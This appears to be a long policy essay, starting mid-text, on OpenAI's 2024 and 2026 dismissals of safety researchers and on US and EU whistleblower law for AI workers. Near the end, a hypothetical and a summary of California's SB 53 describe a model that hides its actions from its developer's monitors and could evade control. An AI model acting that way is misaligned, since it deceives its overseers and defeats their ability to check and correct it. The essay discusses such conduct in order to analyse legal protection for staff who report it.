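Because most suspects may be innocent, they need a real chance to correct a mistake in the accusation. Giving them specific written charges is a good start. An employee told "you sent this test result to this person on 3 May" can reply that a manager had approved it, whereas "you mishandled sensitive information" is almost impossible to answer. The company can usually name the information and the date of the alleged violation without revealing how its monitoring works.

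The employee then needs access to the evidence and time to reply before the company decides. Suspending the employee's accounts stops further copying, but can also cut them off from any email that proves they had permission. The company could keep a copy of the account and let the employee search it under supervision. It should secure the devices and accounts before it presents the charges, given how quickly Li allegedly changed his password.

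An appeal should be heard by someone other than the person who made the decision, with the power to reinstate the employee or reduce the sanction. This matters most if the employee has criticised the company, because managers may welcome a reason to dismiss them, or staff may believe the managers did even when the evidence was good.

A reviewer from outside management could be a board member or an external lawyer. The reviewer would need clearance to see the secret in question, and might favor the company if it chooses and pays them. To reduce that risk, employees could have a say in the choice, and the company could set the reviewer's term and fee in advance.

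Companies concerned about time and expense can reserve the full procedure for cases that could end in dismissal, since a misaddressed email does not need a full hearing. In the serious cases, a reviewer would examine each claim separately, as Chhabria did with the charges against Ding, and might accept that an employee sent a file but reject the company's account of why.

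## The dismissals of OpenAI safety researchers in 2024 and 2026

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, and in autumn 2026 it dismissed three more for mishandling sensitive information. It has not published its evidence in either case. Most of the detail comes from four of the five researchers, who dispute the company's reasons, and from journalists' sources.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024

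Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much more capable than themselves. He gave his account of his dismissal in a June 2024 podcast interview, which Transformer summarises in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

The dispute started with an internal memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the leadership about security. The leadership made clear it was very unhappy with him for going to the board, and the human resources department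 gave him an official warning.

On this account, the memo went only to colleagues and directors, so the warning was not about a leak. Executives may reasonably want to hear about a problem before the board does, but some of them had already read this memo. Its criticism was plausible, given RAND's findings that year on security at frontier companies.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later, after he shared a different document with outside researchers (three, according to Free Press Journal). It covered preparedness, safety and security measures. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028. He replied that the timeline was already public, because OpenAI had mentioned, in a preparedness document published months earlier,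 that it wanted to solve alignment in four years.

His reply is only partly convincing. Readers of the public document could guess when OpenAI expected to need a solution, but a statement of the company's plans is more informative than a guess. Still, a rival could do very little with that one line, and it seems a weak reason to dismiss someone.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, and that without it he would have received another warning. If so, he lost his job partly for telling directors about a security problem. But he is the only source for this conversation, and OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

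Aschenbrenner also said that, before his dismissal, a company lawyer asked him whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Questions about his loyalty and actions might help an investigator look for a motive. By his account, the lawyer also asked whether the government should be involved in artificial general intelligence. His opinion on that could hardly help establish whether a document contained secrets.

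Little is publicly known about Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed at the same time. The Information, which broke the story, relied on one informed person and could not establish what either man had leaked. It reported that Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. These reports do not connect Izmailov to Aschenbrenner's document or include a statement from him. His case therefore cannot support any claim about how OpenAI treats safety researchers, especially since he had already left safety work.

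The Information also reported that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. The dismissals were among the first staffing changes to become public after Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The timing made some people suspicious, but it is also consistent with an ordinary leak inquiry.

### From the Astra article to the dismissals of 2026

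In summer 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were all working on issues that extended beyond OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was promoting an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable. Wang, who had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. According to the letter Korbak and colleagues later wrote, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing.

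METR's inquiry had already caused friction. According to the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction of the case, carried by Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not view the company's intellectual property. Korbak thought METR would get too little access.

On 1 September, The Information published its article about Astra's design. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. The security team then called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of passing information about model designs to an outside safety researcher.

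The investigators saw on the phones that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with that person. A week later, OpenAI called the researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that his meeting was with the head of safety, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

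The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, either on the day of the dismissals or within a few days of them. Its sources said that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not identify the researchers, the organisation or the information, but one of the reporters soon named the researchers. The three later said that they had not told the press about their dismissals. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation.

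By 7 October the researchers had written to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. An unnamed research leader replied in a staff memo that day, agreeing with their recommendations and denying that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI gave the memo to journalists. The researchers published their letter on 8 October, and each also published a separate post about the reasons they were given for their dismissal.

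OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. In a note reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They stood by the decision but did not describe the violations. They wrote that the company generally keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange would not be productive. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

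### The suspected leak about Astra

The leak started the investigation, but OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being The Information's source. The three deny it and say they do not know who was. They also argue that they had no reason to leak, because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since companies negotiate such limits more easily in private. But someone who feared an opaque design might have wanted the public to hear about it, so their work does not rule out a motive.

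Investigators apparently suspected that an OpenAI employee leaked information to Ryan Greenblatt, who then passed it to a reporter. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. "I take confidentiality very seriously and never share such information with reporters", he told the Wall Street Journal. METR has since hired him. Both METR and his former employer, Redwood Research, said they take confidentiality seriously.

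Even if the denial is true, an employee could have told Greenblatt something that OpenAI had not cleared. Showing that he knew confidential things would prove little, because OpenAI had let him read its agents' logs for METR's inquiry. Investigators would have to find a design detail that he knew and had no permission to know. Published accounts of the phone searches do not mention such a detail.

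### Messages on Signal

Of the allegations, the use of Signal is the one whose facts are least disputed. Korbak said that he communicated with Greenblatt on Signal and on OpenAI's internal Slack. He and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

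OpenAI's rules on channels allow it to object to these chats even if they contained no secrets. Korbak's use of Slack strengthens the objection, because he evidently had an approved way to reach Greenblatt. The objection would be weaker if other staff and their managers routinely used Signal for work. Korbak's remark that disappearing messages are standard practice throughout Silicon Valley suggests that they did. An unenforced rule is a poor basis for an immediate dismissal, unless the company has warned staff that it will start enforcing it.

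The duty to keep records could matter more than the choice of app. If OpenAI's lawyers had told staff to preserve messages about the Hugging Face attack, Korbak may have destroyed evidence by letting messages about the inquiry disappear. OpenAI has not publicly said that it gave such an instruction or that he broke one.

Disappearing messages are also weak evidence of a leak. Suppose that 90% of people who leak secrets over Signal turn the setting on, and so do 60% of innocent users in the same circles. If investigators thought there was a 10% chance that someone had leaked, finding it turned on should raise their estimate to only about 14%.

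### Korbak's contacts with METR

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI's only stated reason for dismissing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details of what he had said or when. He pointed out that "talking to METR was my job". Later that month he told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's reason was a breach of trust, because he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". The two descriptions are compatible if the complaint was mainly about Signal. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

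The researchers wrote in the letter that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work, and that Korbak "made every effort" to act within the policies as they then stood. That wording does not rule out a mistake. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR but did not entitle him to tell METR everything, particularly as the inquiry covered only certain topics and dates. He had argued for wider access, so OpenAI may have suspected him of providing some of it himself. No public evidence shows that he did.

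### Balesni's proposal

Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his proposal for limits on opaque designs. According to the letter, he also kept his managers informed and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had discussed the proposal itself with one director and one executive. Either of them could confirm part of his account. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted it, but this is only weak support because the company has not commented on individual cases.

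Greenblatt, the recipient, had already drafted a similar proposal, so much of the argument in Balesni's version was probably familiar to him. To show that Balesni's version revealed a secret, OpenAI would need to point to something in it that Greenblatt could not have known, such as a hint about which designs the company was testing.

By Balesni's account, OpenAI's complaint was about more than one document. He wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. An employer can limit such conversations, but an employee can't know in advance how much is "too much".

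### Wang's access to an executive's email

Wang says that OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. This allegation is different because it does not involve an outside organisation.

According to the letter, she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so, and she could not remove it herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without marking whose they were. In September, nearly a year after her first request to IT, she says she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it to the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and did not share the contents.

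If this is accurate, OpenAI had neglected a routine security task, and Wang did what companies usually want from someone who makes a mistake. According to the Wall Street Journal's paraphrase, the OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company "didn't have a problem with the access itself". That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, though it could mean that OpenAI objected to how often she opened the executive's messages or to what she did with them.

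The letter also mentions rumours about "a shared board-level memo". The researchers say OpenAI never raised the matter with them, and they believe the rumours rest on a mistaken assumption. The memo could be related to the email allegation or to the further breach OpenAI has mentioned, but neither side has publicly connected it to either.

### The claim of a pattern

OpenAI's statements became somewhat more detailed during October, as the table shows. The 1 October statement appears in thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the Wall Street Journal's first report.

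| Date and recipient | What OpenAI said | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October, Wall Street Journal (thezvi) | The three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and not only by sharing it with an outside firm | What the information was |
| 9 October, public note (Financial Express) | The investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described | Whether the three know what the breach was |
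| By 9 October, Fortune (Forlini) | The three showed a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations | How many violations each person committed |
| October, NPR (KJZZ) | They violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator | What other work was involved |
| Late October, Wall Street Journal (Hindustan Times) | Signal was unapproved but not the sole reason; Wang's access was not itself a problem | What the other reasons were |

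OpenAI has maintained since its first statement that the misconduct went beyond contact with an outside group. That consistency counts slightly in its favour, because a company inventing reasons under pressure might have changed them more. But none of the statements identifies a document, a date or a specific rule, so outsiders cannot check them. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also found that the company would not be more specific.

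OpenAI also describes the three as a group. A pattern across three people could mean that each broke several rules, or that each made one mistake and the company counted the mistakes together. An employee accused as part of a group finds it harder to defend their own conduct.

### Could it have been a clear breach?

If the three broke clear rules, the company's policies should already have forbidden what they did, and its records should identify specific messages or files. Colleagues who did the same things should have been treated similarly.

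Some of the record is consistent with dismissals for misconduct rather than retaliation. Before any of these events, OpenAI's published examples of misconduct, revised in January 2026, covered both the use of unapproved channels and improper access to systems. Investigators also questioned other employees, but only three dismissals became public, which suggests that OpenAI distinguished between cases. The company also had reasons to avoid these dismissals, since they came less than three weeks after Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and accusations of retaliation were easy to foresee. thezvi argued that firing the researchers for safety advocacy would have been "deeply stupid". This makes retaliation somewhat less likely, although executives sometimes make decisions that hurt their company.

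OpenAI's public silence is compatible with a clear breach. A company may want to protect former employees' privacy or prepare for a lawsuit, and it may be unable to describe a leaked secret without revealing it again. OpenAI may also have learned caution from experience. thezvi notes that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly why it was dismissing him, and that his account made the company look worse.

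If the three are right that OpenAI gave them nothing in writing, these reasons do not fully explain why. Privacy does not justify withholding allegations from the people accused. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly about any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. But lawyers often advise employers to write down as little as possible, so the lack of a letter does not show that OpenAI lacked evidence.

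### Could OpenAI have applied unclear rules after the fact?

The researchers' letter supports this explanation most directly. They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and worried that conduct that was normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. If they are right, other staff probably behaved similarly without punishment, and OpenAI probably had to write clearer rules afterwards.

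METR's inquiry was new to everyone involved, so gaps in the rules are plausible. In 2024 Aschenbrenner likewise said that sharing a cleaned document with outsiders was normal, so OpenAI may have left the same uncertainty in place for two years. The research leader who answered the letter agreed with its recommendations, including one to set out how staff may work with outside groups. There would have been less reason to agree to that if OpenAI's rules had already been clear and well known.

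In November, OpenAI did introduce more precise rules for conversations with its new outside assessors. But a company would also tighten its rules after a clear breach, so this is only limited evidence that changing norms on outside collaboration explain the dismissals. That explanation also fits Wang's case poorly, because her case involved a leftover permission and a disputed number of emails, neither of which had anything to do with those norms.

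OpenAI says that its policies were clear. That could be true of some policies and not others. A general ban on unapproved apps can be clear even if nobody has decided how it applies to an urgent investigation with outsiders who do not work on the company's systems.

### Could it have been retaliation?

According to The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that he had been warning for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and that he believed OpenAI fired him for these warnings. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. If they are right, we would expect to find that OpenAI treated critics more harshly than other staff who broke the same rules, and that managers' messages show the criticism influenced the decision.

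The main evidence is who was dismissed. One commentator quoted by thezvi linked the three to OpenAI's biggest recent safety developments: the petition for slower development, the Hugging Face investigation and the attempt to agree a monitorability standard. All three had also voiced alarm in public, and the reasons for their dismissals seem to have had little in common. If Aschenbrenner's account is true, OpenAI had earlier punished him more severely because of an internal warning.

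However, an honest leak inquiry could easily have identified the same people. The investigators were looking for someone who knew about model designs, worried about them and talked to Greenblatt. Nearly everyone who fitted that description would have been a safety researcher, and many would have criticised the company. The overlap between critics and suspects is therefore weaker evidence of motive than it first appears.

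OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of criticism. Korbak said publicly that he was glad to be allowed to complain about the company, and the three wrote in their letter that they could disagree openly until OpenAI dismissed them. There are no reports that OpenAI dismissed the other employees who signed the petition. By Balesni's own account, senior people supported the work on the cross-company proposal. Someone at the company might still have seen the proposal as a greater threat than public complaints, because an agreement could have stopped OpenAI from using profitable designs.

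### What could settle the question

The explanations can overlap. OpenAI may have found a real violation that it would have forgiven in someone less critical, or one whose seriousness depended on an unclear rule. The explanation may also differ from person to person, if one researcher broke a rule and another was treated unfairly. Based on the public record, Korbak and Balesni appear to have used an app that OpenAI had not approved. The record does not establish that any of the three disclosed a secret, or that their safety advocacy played no part in the decision.

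Most of the evidence that could distinguish these possibilities is in OpenAI's hands.

| Missing evidence | Would suggest a clear breach if it showed | Would suggest unclear rules or retaliation if it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the policies on outside contacts and messaging | A ban that covered METR's inquiry from the start | A ban that OpenAI wrote or extended after the chats |
| Balesni's text and his authorisation | An unpublished design detail, or permission only to talk | No secrets, and a manager's approval to send the text |
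| Email logs and Wang's requests to IT | Many deliberate visits to the executive's messages | One mistaken click after an ignored request to remove her access |
| Outcomes for other staff who used Signal or spoke to Greenblatt | Similar sanctions for similar conduct | Milder treatment for people who had not criticised OpenAI |
| The investigators' report and managers' messages | A decision based on specific violations | Complaints about the researchers' opinions or their support for METR |

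An independent reviewer could examine all of this without publishing it. The letter is addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and the committee might order such a review. None has been publicly announced.

### Effects on remaining staff

Most of the reports of fear inside OpenAI come from the people it dismissed. In their letter, they wrote that the way the company handled and described the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues said people were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns internally. Wang wrote that employees were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three, and concluded that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, "without being told why".

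Employees who had left earlier made similar criticisms. Pamela Mishkin, quoted by thezvi, wrote that embedded evaluators can work only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both executives and the evaluators. She expected the dismissals to discourage dissent. Girish Sastry wrote that OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Neither was describing events they had seen inside the company that autumn.

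OpenAI disputes this account. Its research leaders wrote, without giving figures, that critical debates about safety happen every day and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

thezvi observed that current OpenAI staff had not commented publicly on the dispute at all. Fear would explain that, but so would respect for colleagues' privacy or an instruction from the company's lawyers. The people most affected by a chilling effect are also the least likely to describe it to a journalist. Better evidence would come from an anonymous staff survey, or from a comparison of how many safety concerns employees raised before and after October.

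Employees can become more cautious without knowing who was right. An engineer who believes that the three committed a serious breach, but cannot find out what it was, may still avoid a legitimate conversation with an evaluator. OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes would reassure staff more if they knew why it did not apply to Wang, who says she reported her own mistake.

The dismissals also interrupted Korbak's work on Astra's decline in monitorability and Balesni's talks with other companies about opaque designs. OpenAI says it still supports an industry-wide commitment, but has not said publicly who took over either task.

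### Later rules and official inquiries

The researchers asked for a general rule on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, but OpenAI has not published one. Its November agreements cover conversations with only four assessors.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

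The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers give a slightly different account, denying that they shared anything confidential and saying that the outside contacts were part of their jobs. This difference could affect their legal protection.

The House letter also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the account is true, it shows that staff could raise a concern and that managers could ignore it, but not that anyone suffered for speaking up.

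The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Their letter was not a subpoena, and no reply from OpenAI had become public by late November.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November, alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed "an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* does not mention the dismissals. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal records about how managers handled safety warnings, and some of those might concern the three researchers. Press coverage up to late November mentions no lawsuit by the researchers.

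## Disclosures the law protects

Courts will not enforce a term in a confidentiality agreement that a statute forbids, so a legislature can let employees report certain dangers or crimes to certain people, whatever they have signed. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement stays in force. Even if the law protects an employee who sends a test result to the attorney general, the company can still sue her for sending it to a rival.

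Some of these laws stop a company from suing the employee. Others stop it from retaliating, for example by dismissing or demoting her. She may have one kind of protection without the other. Her protection depends on whom a law covers, which subjects it covers, who may receive the report, and what remedy she has if the company punishes her anyway. A report on a covered subject may have no protection if she makes it to someone the law doesn't cover as a recipient.

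| Law | Who | Subject | Recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's frontier AI law | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the law's transparency rules | State attorney general; a federal authority; a person with authority over the employee; a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Lawsuit for damages, court orders and legal fees |
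| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies; a person with authority over the employee; a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Lawsuit; penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Any individual, including contractors | Suspected violations of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Defence against trade-secret claims, but no job protection |
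| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff | The SEC can penalise a company that impedes a report |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with work-related information | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Company channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Remedies under national law; no liability for necessary disclosures |

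### California's two laws

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists it as in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

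*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to be frontier developers under the law. Companies often keep secret how much computing power they use, so employees may know better than outsiders whether the law applies to their employer.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A company therefore probably could not punish a covered employee for emailing a protected disclosure to the attorney general, even if the company had not approved email as a channel.

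It is less clear who counts as a covered employee, and a court may have to decide. A narrow reading would cover only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, while a broad one might cover much of the staff. LawAI points out that critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that causes a loss of property, so anyone who works on information security arguably addresses the risk of such an incident.

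The subject matter is narrower than the phrase "catastrophic risk" suggests. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
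- Evade the control of its developer or user.

If a person directs the model to attack a power grid, the risk falls outside the definition however large the damage.

Under the statute, raising concerns about weak security is protected only if the employee reasonably believes that the weakness creates a danger of this size or breaks the law's transparency rules. Guides to the law sometimes describe the protection more broadly. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), written for lawyers, lists "raising concerns about inadequate security protocols" among the protected acts.

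California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee, but only for reporting violations of law. SB 53 created new legal duties for companies, so the two statutes overlap. Any employee is now protected when reporting that a large developer has made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, ignored its own published safety framework, or failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

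Section 1102.5 does not apply to policies that protect trade secrets, or to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets (subdivision (g)). SB 53's section on covered employees does not repeat this exception. A safety researcher who attaches a model's design to her report is therefore better protected than a product engineer who files the same report.

SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation but does not let private citizens sue over its other requirements, according to the National Law Review. The employee has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to act against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

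LawAI notes that the maximum official penalty for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 penalty is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million, so most of the deterrence has to come from employees' lawsuits.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Covered employees can use this channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. If the company discovers who sent an honest but poorly supported report, the sender may have no claim under SB 53.

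### Federal law and the 2024 complaint

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, and someone who sues over retaliation can give it to their lawyer.

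Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that does. A company that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify in a federal trade-secret suit. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants. It doesn't stop a company from dismissing anyone, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access, so an engineer who bypasses access controls to collect evidence is still liable.

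Securities law protects a narrower set of reports. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the commission's staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Securities law also lets people who report to the SEC sue over retaliation.

Whistleblowers relied on this rule in the complaint they sent the SEC in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that employees had to waive whistleblower awards, which can reach 30% of the penalties the SEC collects. They asked the commission to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right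 to make protected disclosures.

Being privately owned would not have given OpenAI a defence. In 2023 Monolith Resources, another private company, paid the SEC $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower awards. But the SEC's rule helps an AI safety researcher only if her concern also involves securities law. A company does not violate securities law just by having a dangerous model, though it might by lying to investors about the danger.

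The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties, would close much of this gap. It would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities and violations of federal law. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. These protections would apply to current and former employees and contractors.

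The bill has made little progress since 15 May 2025, when Grassley introduced it and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which tracks the bill, still showed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Twenty-two groups have urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

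### Other states and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than California's. It covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that harm to a single person can be enough. In most cases the worker must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Section 740 will also protect reports of suspected breaches of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, once that act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

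An amendment to the Illinois Whistleblower Act, in effect since 1 January 2025, protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a government agency or a supervisor. Neither Illinois's nor California's general whistleblower law mentions AI, but a worker at an AI company in Illinois may be protected when reporting a danger too small to qualify under California law.

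The EU directive, adopted in 2019, takes effect through each member state's own laws. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. These breaches could include a developer's failure to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a very capable model. The directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule while technically complying with it.

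Under Article 21 of the directive, people who meet the directive's conditions do not break their duty of secrecy if they reasonably believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Disclosing a trade secret in this way is also lawful. Contracts cannot waive these rights.

EU workers may go public about a breach only if they have reported it to an authority that has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can, however, go public at once if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably not deal with the breach or could not protect them from retaliation. A researcher in Paris may be able to use these rules, but a colleague in San Francisco on a Californian contract probably cannot.

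### One memo, three recipients

Suppose a safety researcher works in California for a large frontier developer. She finds that an unreleased model disguised its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary coding work. She believes the model could carry out a major cyberattack without human direction. Her managers plan to keep using it. She writes a memo containing agent logs, test results and two pages on the model's architecture that explain why the monitors failed.

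**The state attorney general** is her safest choice outside the company. Assessing such risks is her job, so she is a covered employee under almost any reading of the law, and SB 53 names the attorney general as a recipient. The company could still dispute the size of the danger. She doesn't have to be right, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the model could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident. The fact that it hides its coding errors is only indirect evidence that it could.

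Under SB 53, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer outside a test in order to subvert monitoring, and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If she reasonably believes the company missed that deadline, she can report a violation of law, which may be easier than relying on her estimate of future harm alone.

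Legal protection depends partly on who receives the report. SB 53 does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient for employees' reports, although companies send their incident reports there. Section 1102.5 covers reports to government agencies in general, but only reports of violations. A researcher who tells that office about a danger that breaks no law may therefore have no protection under either statute. The federal testers at CAISI probably count as "a federal authority", but the UK AI Security Institute does not, even if it has tested the same model.

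The company might also sue her under trade-secret law over the two pages on architecture, even though SB 53 stops it from using a contract or policy against her. The federal immunity applies to reports of a suspected violation, while SB 53 also protects reports of a danger that may be legal. A court might well hold that SB 53 authorised the disclosure, but neither law settles the point. She can reduce the risk by identifying a possible violation in her report and leaving out design details that the attorney general does not need.

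Even a fully protected report may achieve little. LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

Sending the memo to the board carries less risk of a trade-secret claim than sending it outside the company, because directors can normally see the company's secrets. Her protection from dismissal depends on whether the recipient is "a person with authority over" her. The board as a whole probably qualifies because it controls the company. A single director usually cannot give an employee orders, so a private email to one is less clearly protected.

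Unusual corporate structures add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business but may not be the researcher's legal employer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not manage staff. The researcher would be safer using the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires and copying in a manager. Directors must receive summaries of the reports made through that channel.

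An employee may still be protected if the board already knows about the problem she reports. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 covers a report of a violation even if the recipient already knew about it. SB 53 uses similar language, but the court was not interpreting SB 53.

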